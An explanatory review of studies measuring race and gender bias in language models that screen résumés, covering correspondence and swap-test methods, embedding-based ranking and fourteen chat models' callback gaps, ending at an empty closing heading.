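# Race, ethnicity and gender bias in language models' hiring decisions, and its relation to other judgement biases

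## How bias in hiring and in model judgements is measured

Recruiters, teachers and editors now leave some of their reading to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An employer can give a model a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to call the applicant. A teacher can give it two essays and ask which is better. Both assume that the verdict depends only on the qualifications or the writing. Researchers test that assumption by changing an irrelevant cue, a feature of the input that should not affect the verdict, such as a name, a position in a list or an author label. If the verdict changes, something is wrong, but identifying the problem takes more work.

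*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two résumés for an HR administrator, one under the name Mrs. Emily Walker and the other under Mr. Ryan Allen, with the same work history, education and skills, word for word. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played the role of a recruiter and estimated a salary for each. Across all 2,484 résumés that the researchers paired in this way, its estimates were on average $899 higher for the male version.

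A difference like this shows that the model's estimate depends on something besides the work record, but not necessarily gender. The Walker version also describes an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the Allen version describes a "technical" professional and "technical lead", and any of those words could have changed the estimate. A single pair is even weaker evidence of gender bias, because estimates for individual résumés in the same experiment moved in both directions.

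### The correspondence experiment

Comparing how often each group passes a screen does not show whether a model is biased. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have distinguished bias in the model from differences in experience between the groups.

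A correspondence experiment removes that ambiguity. The researcher submits applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and compares the responses. Social scientists and government agencies have used the method for at least fifty years to study landlords and prosecutors as well as employers. It suits any decision based on documents alone.

The best-known example is a study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), who answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-coded names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-coded names, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% callback rate for Black-coded names.

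In a much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's biggest companies. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send every vacancy four pairs of applications a day or two apart. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They counted a callback if the employer tried to reach the applicant by phone, email or text within 30 days. The callback rate was 25.1% for White-named applications and 23.0% for Black-named ones. The callback gap is the difference between two such rates in percentage points, here 2.1.

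Discrimination varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often overall, even though some firms favoured men and others favoured women; the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms. A Black name also lowered women's contact rate by about 1.4 percentage points more than men's.

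Later papers give two figures for the racial gap. Keita and colleagues give 2.1 points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give 1.6 and describe it as the gap that remains with employer-by-occupation fixed effects, which compare applications only within the same employer and type of job. The original study supports the larger figure. Its raw difference is 2.0 points, and its main regression, which controls for the other résumé traits, region and period, gives 2.05, reported as 2.1. The abstract of the working-paper version (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021) already gives 2.1.

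The main results of the 2022 paper do not include a 1.6-point gap with the adjustment that Gao and colleagues describe, though the paper does contain two numbers close to 1.6. One is the gap for a particular reference applicant (a man under 40 with no listed club, pronouns or associate degree, applying in the first wave) in a regression that lets the effects of other traits differ by race. The other, 1.64, is the average firm's gap in an appendix estimate of how discrimination varies across firms. It is unclear whether Gao and colleagues took their figure from either. The choice between 1.6 and 2.1 as the human gap affects comparisons with models, because the 2.12-point gap that they measured for GPT-3.5-turbo is well above 1.6 but about the same as 2.1.

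### Points and percentages

The callback gaps in the two field experiments look similar in percentage points but very different as percentages. Kline and colleagues compare their result with those of Nunley and colleagues (2015) and Agan and Starr (2018), and adding the 2004 experiment makes the pattern clear. The approximate callback rates for the 2015 and 2018 studies are calculated by dividing the gap in percentage points by the gap as a percentage.

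| Experiment | Callback gap, White minus Black | Callback rate for Black-coded names | Gap as a share of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 3.2 points | 6.5% | about 50% |
| Nunley and colleagues | 2.6 points | about 15% | 17% |
| Agan and Starr | 2.4 points | about 10% | 23% |
| Kline and colleagues | 2.1 points | 23% | 9% |

The gaps in percentage points are within about one point of each other, but the relative gaps differ more than fivefold, mostly because employers in the newest experiment called back far more people. The experiments also covered different employers, and very large firms may discriminate less than small ones, so the fall from 50% to 9% does not measure progress since 2004.

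This caution matters even more for models. A model's acceptance rate can be 90% or 5%, depending on the model and the wording of the request. A gap of two percentage points is about 2% of the first rate and 40% of the second. Some experiments do not produce callback rates. Gaebler and colleagues report differences in ratings as fractions of a standard deviation, and Keita and colleagues report salary gaps as percentages of the average estimate for women. The number of interviews lost to a small difference in ratings depends on the employer's cutoff and how many applicants score close to it.

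### From employers to language models

Researchers can apply the same method to a language model by prompting it to act as the employer. Gao and colleagues tell the model that it is an HR hiring manager. They give it the firm, job title, location and date of a real posting, along with a single candidate profile, and ask for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to zero. They used 6,007 postings for entry-level US jobs and built four pairs of profiles for each, with names from the lists used in the two human experiments.

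The model version of the test can control for differences between applications more strictly than the original. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Kline and colleagues randomly varied the schools, work histories and layouts. The two groups therefore matched on average, but no two applications matched exactly. A model that receives each prompt in a fresh session has no memory of the previous one, so the two profiles can be identical except for the name.

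That makes the single pair informative. A discordant pair is one in which one application receives yes and the other no. Among employers, such a pair might reflect the name, the work history or the day the application arrived. In a model test with identical profiles only the name and random variation remain as explanations. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model accepts only the White-named applicant 40 times and only the Black-named applicant 20 times. The callback gap is 2 points. It would also be 2 points if the counts were 130 and 110, but in that case the name would have changed the outcome in 24% of pairs instead of 6%. The gap measures the net advantage of one group, and the number of discordant pairs indicates how often the name mattered to anyone. (The split between the two counts is also what a test of statistical significance for matched pairs works from.)

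Gaebler and colleagues asked models to rate applicants instead of giving a yes or no. They made eight synthetic versions of each real application, which included a transcript of a video interview, to cover every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and drew the college at random from three Texas universities so that it wouldn't reveal the applicant's race or gender. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated every version. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and mostly rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. This racial gap is the opposite of the one found among human employers, which is one reason not to assume that models simply copy employers' biases.

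The researchers also asked each model to state the race and gender of the synthetic applicants, a check that field experimenters usually cannot make. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, and the shortfalls came mainly from weaker models that refused or gave no usable answer. Without this check, a gap of zero might only mean that the models had failed to identify the applicants' race or gender.

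### Models as judges, and the swap test

A language model that screens résumés is one example of an LLM judge, a model used to score texts or choose the better of two. Developers also use LLM judges to compare answers from rival chatbots, and they can grade essays or review research papers.

In single scoring, the model rates one item alone, as in both hiring experiments above. In pairwise choice, it sees two items together and picks one. Single scoring is closer to how an employer screens applications as they arrive, but a coarse scale can hide a weak preference, since two versions of a résumé may both get a 4. Pairwise choice reveals such a preference by making the model pick one, but the order of the items can also influence the choice. The format can therefore change the conclusion. Keita and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues (2025) in which models that passed explicit tests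 of bias still showed stereotyped preferences when they compared two candidates.

A swap test is the natural way to check for bias when a model compares two different items. The researcher runs the comparison, swaps the items' names, labels or positions, and runs it again. For example, a model might compare a CV showing hospital experience with one showing school experience, under the names Emily and Ryan. If the model picks the hospital CV both times, its choice depended on the content, whereas if it picks Emily both times, its choice depended on the name. The verdict shift is the change in a judge's choices when the researcher swaps the labels on two otherwise unchanged texts.

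When a model chooses between two CVs, researchers need to swap the names and the order separately, because models used as judges are known to be influenced by order, length and other features unrelated to quality. If Emily's CV always comes first, a preference for the first CV will look like a preference for women. Two CVs, two names and two positions give four arrangements, and researchers need all four to separate the effects of CV, name and position.

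### What a name carries besides race

A first name and surname convey race and gender but also, as Keita and colleagues note, education, income and citizenship. An employer who passes over an applicant with a distinctively Black name might be reacting to race, to a guess about the applicant's social class, or to both.

Kline and colleagues checked whether employers were reacting to the social class a name suggests. They used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and the names within a group differ in the family income and education that usually go with them. If class mattered to employers, some names in a group should have had higher contact rates than others. The rates within each group differed no more than chance would produce, and the same held for surnames. Kline and colleagues conclude that the names mainly conveyed race and gender. This is good evidence against a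 class signal that varies from name to name, but the test cannot detect one that all the distinctively Black names share. The result also doesn't carry over from employers to language models, which may associate quite different things with the same name.

The choice of names also limits the findings. Kline and colleagues counted a first name as distinctive only if more than 90% of the people who had it belonged to one race. Gaebler and colleagues ranked names from North Carolina's voter file by how strongly they predicted a group and kept the top twenty for each. Such names make the signal clear, but many applicants have names that only weakly indicate their race, and the experiments don't measure how those applicants fare.

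One remedy is to add cues besides the name. Keita and colleagues gave each version a clause about affiliations and languages, reasoning that recruiters rarely learn an applicant's background from a name alone. When they asked four models to identify the group, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions in only 8% of answers, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing another version with the White one is therefore closer to comparing an applicant whose group is signalled with one whose group is not. Adding more cues also makes it harder to tell which of them affected the result.

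### Sensitivity first, discrimination second

Language models also react to changes that have nothing to do with identity. Keita and colleagues list several found in earlier research: how many fragments the model's software splits a name into, the template and wording of the prompt, and edits to a résumé with no demographic content. Identical requests can also return different answers. A changed verdict on its own is therefore evidence that the model is sensitive to a cue. To call it an effect of race or gender, a researcher has to show that swapping names between groups changes the verdict more than repeating the request or swapping names within a group does. The effect should also keep the same direction across many names and résumés.

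An applicant can lose an interview whether a model reacts to the race a name suggests or only to its unfamiliar spelling, and the model is a poor screener in either case. Kline and colleagues measure unequal treatment "however motivated", since US law forbids employers to act on perceived race even when they believe it predicts performance. The reason for the unequal treatment matters more when choosing a remedy. Removing names might be enough for a model that reacts only to unfamiliar spellings, but would do much less for one that infers race from the rest of the application.

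Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real applications and found that the differences in pass rates between groups hardly changed. The models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from the remaining text. A name-swapping experiment would show no callback gap for a system that deletes names before reading applications, even if it marked people down for a race or gender it inferred from the rest of the text.

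## Two large résumé tests in which Black men fared worst

Comparing Black applicants with White ones, and women with men, can hide how Black men fare, because each comparison averages them with another group. Two studies first released in 2024 looked at all four combinations of race and gender. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by similarity to a job description. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) asked chat models to score résumés. Black men came last in both, but the main results for women point in opposite directions.

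### Ranking résumés by similarity

An embedding model does not write answers. It turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. Its developers train it so that the arrows for related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, point in similar directions, while those for unrelated texts point apart. To search a pile of résumés, the system computes a vector for the job description and one for each résumé. It then takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wilson and Caliskan scaled every vector to length 1, which reduces the calculation to multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

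sim(r, d) = v_r · v_d

The system sorts the résumés by this score and passes the top ones to the recruiter. It never assesses whether an applicant could do the job. The name is part of the text, so changing it changes the vector slightly. If one copy of a résumé scored 0.7312 and another 0.7309, and the cutoff fell between them, only the first would reach the recruiter.

Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, all built on Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. The models are now old, but the technique is still in use. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, who mostly work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe embeddings and cosine similarity as representative of the core of modern candidate-matching systems. Their example audit varied gender and age, among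 other traits, but not race.

The 2024 test used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executives to secondary school teachers. Résumés without names scored on average 0.0437 higher against job descriptions from their own occupation than against others, so the ranking reflected relevant experience. The researchers then put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. They used 120 first names, 20 for each of the four groups in the main tests and 40 more White names for a follow-up. In the main tests, each résumé competed with copies of itself under 79 other names. For each job description, the researchers kept the top 10% of versions.

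### What the 85% counts

The best-known result is that the models favoured White names in 85.1% of cases and Black names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the remaining 6.3%. A "case" is a statistical test, not a résumé or a hiring decision. Wilson and Caliskan ran 27 chi-square tests, one for each combination of model and occupation, to check whether the groups' shares of the selected résumés differed by more than chance would explain. White names were significantly ahead in 23. The other two percentages can't be right, since they would correspond to 2.3 and 1.7 tests.

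A count of significant tests doesn't show how large the gap is. Putting each of the 80 names on each of the 20 teaching résumés makes 1,600 versions, so the top 10% is 160 for each of the 52 teaching job descriptions, or 8,320 selections in all. If a single test pools these selections, a split of 51.1% to 48.9% is statistically significant and counts as much toward the headline figure as a split of 90% to 10%.

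Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* when they applied the same measure to four other embedding models. They found uneven selection in 3.66% of job postings on average when they tested each posting separately, and 30.68% when they pooled the postings by occupation. They attributed the increase mainly to the measure's sensitivity.

Later summaries of the figures are easy to misread. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write that Black men's names "were selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's names. This means that none of the 27 tests favoured Black men over White men, not that the models rejected every Black man's résumé.

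### The four groups in the ranking test

Converting the percentages back into numbers of tests makes the results easier to compare. The researchers did not test White men against Black women, or White women against Black men.

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men and all women | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
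| Black men and Black women | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Black women did much better than Black men, even though the models overall favoured White names over Black ones and men's names over women's. The racial gap was also far more consistent among men than among women. Such an effect is called intersectional because it depends on the combination of race and gender. Adding the separate effects of each would wrongly predict that Black women did worst.

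In the table, men did significantly better than women in 14 tests when the races were combined, but in at most nine when the researchers looked at one race at a time (five for White names and four for Black names). Combining the groups makes the test more sensitive and moves the cutoff, which might account for some of the difference, but the paper does not explain it. Within each race, more tests favoured women than men, so the headline finding that these models favour men is weaker than it looks.

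Wilson and Caliskan interpret the models' bias against Black men as a reflection of real hiring discrimination. The evidence on human employers does not fully support this, since in the large field experiment by Kline and colleagues, having a Black name reduced callbacks more for women than for men. The models' preferences also did not match the make-up of each occupation. For example, the models favoured women's names in some tests for engineers, although only 15.4% of US engineers are women. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as a default across jobs, but the tests did not examine that explanation directly.

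### Name frequency and résumé length

The overall racial result depends heavily on which White names the researchers used. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in Dolma, a public collection of text that stood in for Mistral's undisclosed training data. This matches the ratio of White to Black people in the United States. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with 14 tests favouring Black names, six favouring White names and seven showing no significant difference.

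Neither set of White names isolates the effect of race. The models may have penalised rare names rather than Black ones, but the second set of White names differs in more than frequency. It includes Ethel, Mildred, Wilbert, Scotty and Timmy, which may suggest an older applicant or an informal nickname.

Rarity does not explain why Black women did better than Black men, because the women's names are rarer. The paper describes the two sets of names as about equally frequent, but in its own list the women's names have a median of roughly 0.5 million appearances in Dolma, against 1.8 million for the men's. A better alternative explanation is that the 20 Black men's names include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may signal religion or national origin as well as race. Combining the men's names with a fixed surname also produced some very rare full names, such as "Mohammad Williams", which appears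 three times in Dolma, compared with 643,330 times for "John Williams". The researchers did not repeat the comparison between White men and Black men with equally rare names, so the 27 to 0 result may partly reflect frequency.

The researchers also cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, which raised the number of tests with a significant gender difference from 17 to 23. All of the increase came from tests that favoured women, which rose from three to nine. For race, the tests favouring White names fell from 23 to 17, while those favouring Black names rose to nine. A name makes up more of a short document, so its greater influence is unsurprising, but that influence did not always match the headline result.

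Other embedding models give different rankings. With Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, Seshadri and colleagues found that White women were the largest group among the top 10% of résumés for 48% of job postings, and Black men for 4%. With Mistral's mistral-embed, White men were the largest group for 73% of postings and White women for 5%. On average across the four models, swapping a name for one from another group pushed nearly half of the top five résumés out of the top five. Swapping it for another name from the same group, matched for frequency, had a very similar effect. Much of the movement therefore comes from changing the name, whatever group the new name belongs to.

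### Scoring 361,000 constructed résumés

An and colleagues used single scoring instead of ranking, asking a model to rate each résumé from 0 to 100. The earliest version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested only OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The published version added GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b.

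The researchers downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each of 20 entry-level jobs and extracted the work histories, education and skills. They drew from these at random to make about 361,000 fictitious applicants, then randomly gave each a name associated with Black women, White women, Black men or White men. The ranking test used identical copies of each résumé, whereas here the four groups' résumés matched only on average, though each group had about 90,000 applicants. The analysis also controlled for the job, the state and many features of the résumé.

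GPT-3.5 gave the following results, all relative to White men. The last column assumes that an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of all applicants.

| Group | Difference in average score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| White men | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

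GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 can mean that a few applicants scored a full five points lower. If 6% of Black men received 75 instead of 80 and nothing else changed, their average would fall by 0.3. The actual effect on hiring was smaller than 6 percentage points because not every five-point drop puts an applicant below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, the gap between Black women and Black men was 3.1 percentage points.

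The pattern held in jobs with many women and jobs with few, and in repeated random samples of a fifth of the data. Adding a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement, did not remove it. The preference for women was stronger, and the penalty for Black men weaker, for applicants from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. This difference may be linked to state politics, but the researchers treat the link as only suggestive because they had just five states and never mentioned politics in the prompt.

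### How the averages hide Black men

In GPT-3.5's results, a Black name lowered the score by 0.303 among men and raised it by 0.156 among women (the difference between 0.379 and 0.223). These effects average to a reduction of about 0.074, which matches the overall racial gap that An and colleagues report and was only marginally significant. An auditor who tested race alone might conclude that GPT-3.5 had almost no racial bias, although the penalty for Black men was about four times as large as the overall gap.

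Testing gender alone gives women an average advantage of 0.452 points, which combines a gap of 0.223 between White women and White men with one of 0.682 between Black women and Black men. Grouping everyone except White men as a "minority" is even more misleading. That group scored 0.099 points above White men because the gains for women outweighed the loss for Black men.

The penalty for Black men is less widespread across models than the preference for women. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, all five models score women higher, but only "most" score Black men below White men. The same article later calls both patterns consistent across all five models, while the published paper's abstract describes "many models" as biased against Black men. The more cautious wording is safer. The detailed scores above are for GPT-3.5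 only.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés for six combinations of race and gender with résumés that had no name. The effects varied with the platform, the résumé and the group. One version of Gemini penalised only Black men in a test for a human resources job, but the result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Why the results for women differ

Wilson and Caliskan's overall gender test favoured men, while the overall average in the scoring study favoured women. Part of this disagreement comes from how the ranking test combined its groups. In both studies, Black women did better than Black men, and White women did at least slightly better than White men.

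The type of model may explain some of what remains. Developers use post-training to teach chat models to follow instructions and behave acceptably, often with explicit efforts to reduce bias. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) is the published version of the study of teaching applications described earlier. In it, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suspect that these efforts explain why their chat models slightly favoured women and non-White applicants. An and colleagues likewise suggest that developers may have overcorrected. Neither team tested the idea. E5-Mistral, by contrast, was built from a base model trained only to predict text, and was then trained for search. All three tests that favoured women used GritLM, the one embedding model whose developers also trained it to generate text. This fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from a single model.

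The tasks also differed. A chat model that scores one applicant is told to assess that person for a job. An embedding model measures how close two texts are, and in the ranking test it had to separate 80 nearly identical résumés, so even a tiny difference caused by a name could decide who was selected. Wilson and Caliskan also looked mainly at jobs for managers and professionals, while An and colleagues looked at entry-level jobs.

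The models' age is a poor explanation for this disagreement, because the embedding models and GPT-3.5 come from roughly the same period. The direction of bias has, however, changed between generations of chat models.

Neither study ran its résumés through the other's type of model, so the effects of model and task can't be separated. Seshadri and colleagues came closer to separating them by using the same collection of résumés for two tasks. When chat models summarised the résumés, changing the applicant's gender made almost no measurable difference, while changing race made some. When embedding models ranked them, gender and race mattered about equally, and changing either one pushed about 32% of the top résumés off the shortlist on average.

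## Fourteen models given the same matched résumés

The studies described so far used different models and different résumés, so either could explain why their results disagree. Gao and colleagues kept the résumés the same, giving one matched set to fourteen chat models released by eight companies between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-coded names. None of the other thirteen showed a statistically significant preference for White-coded names, and most of them favoured Black-coded names.

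The researchers chose postings from firms like those in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, and identified entry-level jobs by words such as "assistant" and "coordinator" in the title. The prompt gave a few details of each posting, such as the job title, but not the duties or requirements. The researchers excluded one of the 6,007 postings because of missing data. Each model judged four Black-White pairs for each of the remaining 6,006 postings, or 24,024 pairs in total.

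### Working out the gap for GPT-3.5-turbo

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, the discordant pairs, it accepted only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. Pairs with matching answers add equally to both groups' callback rates, so the callback gap (White minus Black) depends only on the discordant ones:

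(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test, a standard method for matched yes-or-no data, measures how surprising the split between 953 and 443 would be if race made no difference. In that case each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. Out of 1,396 tosses, about 698 should favour the White-named applicant, and the count would typically differ from 698 by about 19 (half the square root of 1,396). The actual count was 255 higher, more than 13 times the typical deviation. The test turns this into a single number, with b standing for 953 and c for 443:

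χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

This is roughly the square of the "13 times" above. Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about once in 20 experiments and above 10.83 about once in 1,000, so 185.6 leaves no realistic doubt that the names mattered.

The coin-toss comparison assumes that the pairs are independent, but four came from each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore drew 2,000 random samples of whole postings as well and recalculated the gap for each. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

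The test shows that the gap is real but doesn't show that it is large. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so a gap of 2.12 percentage points reduced callbacks for Black-named applicants by only about 2%. The similar gap among large employers reduced them by about 9%. The gap looks bigger when measured by rejections. The model rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of White-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

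### The thirteen later models

In the table below, a negative racial gap favours Black-coded names and a negative gender gap favours women. An asterisk marks gaps that remain significant after a correction for testing many models. Without the correction, at least one of fourteen unbiased models would appear biased about half the time. The callback rates and discordant pairs come from the race test.

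| Model | Release | Callback rate | Racial gap (White minus Black), points | Discordant pairs | Gender gap (men minus women), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | 5.8% | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | 3.8% | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | 15.2% | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53* |
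| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | 9.2% | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | 4.1% | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | 5.6% | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
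| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | 5.9% | −0.67* |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

All thirteen later models have a negative racial gap, in favour of Black-coded names. Nine of these gaps, ranging from 0.4 to 3.0 points, are significant when each model is tested alone, and seven remain significant after the correction.

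A name may affect individual decisions even when there is no clear gap between groups. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the White-named applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 904, a difference that chance could easily produce (McNemar's statistic is about 0.6). Yet the two applicants received different answers in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. This may be partly because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nearly everyone, which left fewer close decisions for a name to change. Some of the differences may also be random, because a model can answer identical requests differently even at a temperature of zero. Gao and colleagues did not repeat their prompts or swap names within a racial group, so we can't tell how many of the differences were due to race. The net gap is more reliable, since random changes should favour each group equally often.

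### Gender, and its link to race

The gender test compared men and women of the same race in 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man 1,750 times and only the woman 827 times, a gap of 1.92 points in men's favour. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, although the small gap for Gemma-4-31B is not statistically significant after the correction. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap.

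Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.80 percentage points in favour of women is the largest of either kind. The model accepted only a quarter of applicants, so the gap implies that it accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, which made women about a quarter more likely to be accepted.

Gao and colleagues report that the racial and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, which they consider consistent with a single cause in post-training. They don't give a coefficient, but the correlation calculated from their tables is a weak 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women but had no clear racial gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names and only a modest one in favour of women. The results therefore give little reason to expect a model that favours one of these groups to favour the other.

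Some models' acceptance rates also differed between the race and gender tests, for unexplained reasons, although the postings and the prompt were the same. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 42% to 35%. These shifts are larger than any racial or gender gap in the paper, so it is risky to compare these models' racial gaps with their gender gaps.

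### The OpenAI and Llama sequences

The racial gap (White minus Black) in OpenAI's small chat models was +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. Their gender gap (men minus women) went from +1.92 to −1.85 and then to +0.11. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models to counter the bias in their training text, overcorrected, and then got closer to neutral as their methods improved.

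Three models from one company are weak evidence for that account, and the other models do not show the same pattern. The five models from 2025 had an average racial gap of −0.53 points, while the four from 2026 averaged −0.86, further from zero. GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names.

The two Llama models are even harder to interpret. The gap was −3.01 points in the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and −0.16 in the one with 70 billion. Gao and colleagues suggest that size may matter, but the larger model also belongs to a later version of Llama, which Meta released four months later, so changes in training could also explain the difference.

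### An earlier audit of teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues tested several models from around 2023 on applications for teaching jobs in Texas, and their April 2024 paper reports that the models favoured women and applicants who were not White. The case for a reversal between generations of models assumes the opposite, that models from 2023 favoured White applicants and men.

The researchers obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Of the applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic. Each model read a description of the job, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. It then summarized the applicant's qualifications, scored experience, professionalism and fit, and gave an overall rating. The researchers asked for the summary and the extra scores because writing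 out intermediate steps tends to improve a model's answers.

The models modestly preferred women and minority applicants, with average differences of no more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The racial gaps were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral. The published version covered eleven models. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the differences as often "just a few percentage points".

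The researchers used GPT-3.5 to check whether the result depended on details of the prompt. They reworded it by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back, dropped the written summary, left out the interview, and added an instruction to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. They also replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The preference for women and minority applicants persisted each time.

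### How far the reversal holds

Six of the eight models in the Texas audit date from before 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Instant, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Three audits of models sold as GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.5-turbo found different patterns. In the Texas audit, GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants, with gaps roughly average for the group. In the résumé-scoring study described earlier, An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women of both races but marked down Black men. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and White-coded names.

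The model version may explain some of this. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5-turbo several times up to early 2024, and Gao and colleagues don't specify which version they used. The tasks were also very different. In Texas the model read a full application and wrote about it before giving a score, whereas Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and allowed a one-word answer. Because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of those profiles, its answers only show which applicants it rated in the bottom tenth. A model could reject Black-named applicants slightly more often and still give them a higher average score.

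The results from 2024 onwards are much firmer, because thirteen models from eight companies judged the same pairs and none significantly favoured White-coded names. These models did differ from GPT-3.5-turbo on this prompt and these jobs. But the evidence doesn't establish that chat models in general favoured White applicants in 2023 and then changed. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the comparison, and other audits of models from that period had conflicting results.

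The design also limits what an employer can conclude from the later results. Many of the models are small or low-cost versions, such as Haiku, Flash and the "mini" models, and the panel contains none of the most expensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Gao and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the text that such a model normally generates before it answers. All the jobs were entry-level, so the results may not apply to managers or specialists. The prompts were also short, and other experiments have found larger gaps with more realistic prompts.

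### Models released since April 2026

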